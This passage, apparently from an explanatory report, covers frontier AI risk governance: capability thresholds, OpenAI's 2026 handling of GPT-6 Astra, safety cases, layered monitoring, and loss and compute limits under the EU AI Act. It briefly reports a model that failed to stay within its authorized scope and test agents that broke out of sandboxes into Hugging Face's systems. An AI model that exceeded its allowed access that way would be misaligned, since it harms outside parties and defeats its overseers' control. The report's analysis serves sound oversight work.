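The evidence on task scores supports this description. But people often get dependable results from things they grow without understanding them. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. AI developers also have advantages over farmers, because they can copy a network exactly, run it many times on the same input, and change its internal parts to see what happens, as Nanda and colleagues did with a small network.

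Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of catastrophe depends on the comparison with growing things and also on claims about what goals very capable systems would have and how powerful they would become. They argue that developers have to test their methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but that the methods must work on the first system strong enough to do so, because people would not survive to correct a mistake.

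This is an extreme case of a test that differs from actual use. How much the difference matters depends partly on whether abilities grow in small steps, so that each tested system closely resembles the next. Developers can make some steps smaller by extending a model's access gradually, but they can't always control how quickly an ability appears, as the sudden gains on some tasks show.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

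AI companies have to decide what to train and release while these arguments remain unsettled. A common approach is to name dangerous abilities in advance and test each new model for them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

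Developers can apply the High level without a forecast, because the model already exists when they decide whether to release it. The Critical level is harder to apply without one, because the safeguards must be ready while the model is still gaining the ability. Negative results are also hard to interpret. One successful attack shows that a model can attack, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or too little fine-tuning.

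OpenAI faced this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra without waiting for proof, and kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It also extended automated monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

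OpenAI also "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it studied behaviour in smaller ones. These smaller runs had the same purpose as scaling experiments, but no known law relates dangerous behaviour in a small run to behaviour in a large one. On September 1, Axios reported that OpenAI had decided Astra did meet the Critical threshold and would give only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

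OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it because, according to Reuters, it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Tests are most useful in such cases, since a few clear failures can be enough to stop a release. Showing that the model was safe would have required much more evidence.

Testing models for dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs such tests.

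### Safety cases before training continues

A threshold test shows what a model can do, but developers also need to know whether their safeguards are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

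In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to models still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

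By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before wider release.

Since nobody can predict in detail how the next version of a model will behave, these cases have to depend heavily on containment and monitoring. Developers can test both now, but only against the models they already have. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandboxes. Each checkpoint differs only a little from the next, so this is closer to the small steps of conventional engineering than testing with last year's model would be. However, an ability that appears between two checkpoints could still defeat this method.

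OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still help. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will together miss one in a million if their failures are independent, but one in a hundred if they all miss the same difficult actions.

Experience with ordinary software shows that independence should not be assumed. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so if one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of its layers therefore needs evidence that the layers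 fail independently. Confirming the combined rate of one in a million directly would take about 3 million dangerous actions.

### Loss and compute as thresholds

Ability tests give little warning, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed also using the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity. He suggests that developers agree on common limits, defined partly by the loss, and not pass them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

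Pachocki reports that loss on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. He expects further powerful abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

He also says it was not at all clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at those losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's stronger claim that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Snell and colleagues did forecast when models would begin to succeed at a few benchmarks, so the claim is too strong for abilities in general, though it seems fair for the abilities that worry OpenAI. With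 a limit on loss, developers would know when to stop and check their safeguards, but not what to expect if they went further.

Loss also has weaknesses as a common standard, and Pachocki lists several of them himself. Developers differ in the text they train on and the text they use to measure loss, so their figures are not directly comparable. Letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable without lowering its loss. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

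A developer could also stay within a limit by training on less of the kind of text used to measure compliance. Lourie, Hu and Cho's experiments with web pages and code show how much this choice can change a model's apparent position. Outsiders could not easily check for this, because OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

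Competition is one reason for wanting a shared limit despite these problems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom. OpenAI has not turned its proposal into a rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

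The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, which developers can calculate before training begins.

| Basis for a threshold | When developers can know it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | When they plan the run | Gains from better data, design and training methods |
| Loss | By forecast before the run, by measurement during it | Gains from reasoning and post-training |
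| Ability tests | Once a model or checkpoint exists | Abilities that testers do not look for or fail to bring out |

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that fall under either law.

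Meta's largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. No particular ability is known to appear at either threshold, and better methods can make a threshold out of date. With the post-training gains that Epoch AI estimated, a model just below the European threshold could match an older one well above it.

The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, as well as compute used for training, toward its systemic-risk threshold. This makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by having a larger model write the training data. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, but without a predictive theory it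 has to rely largely on tests.
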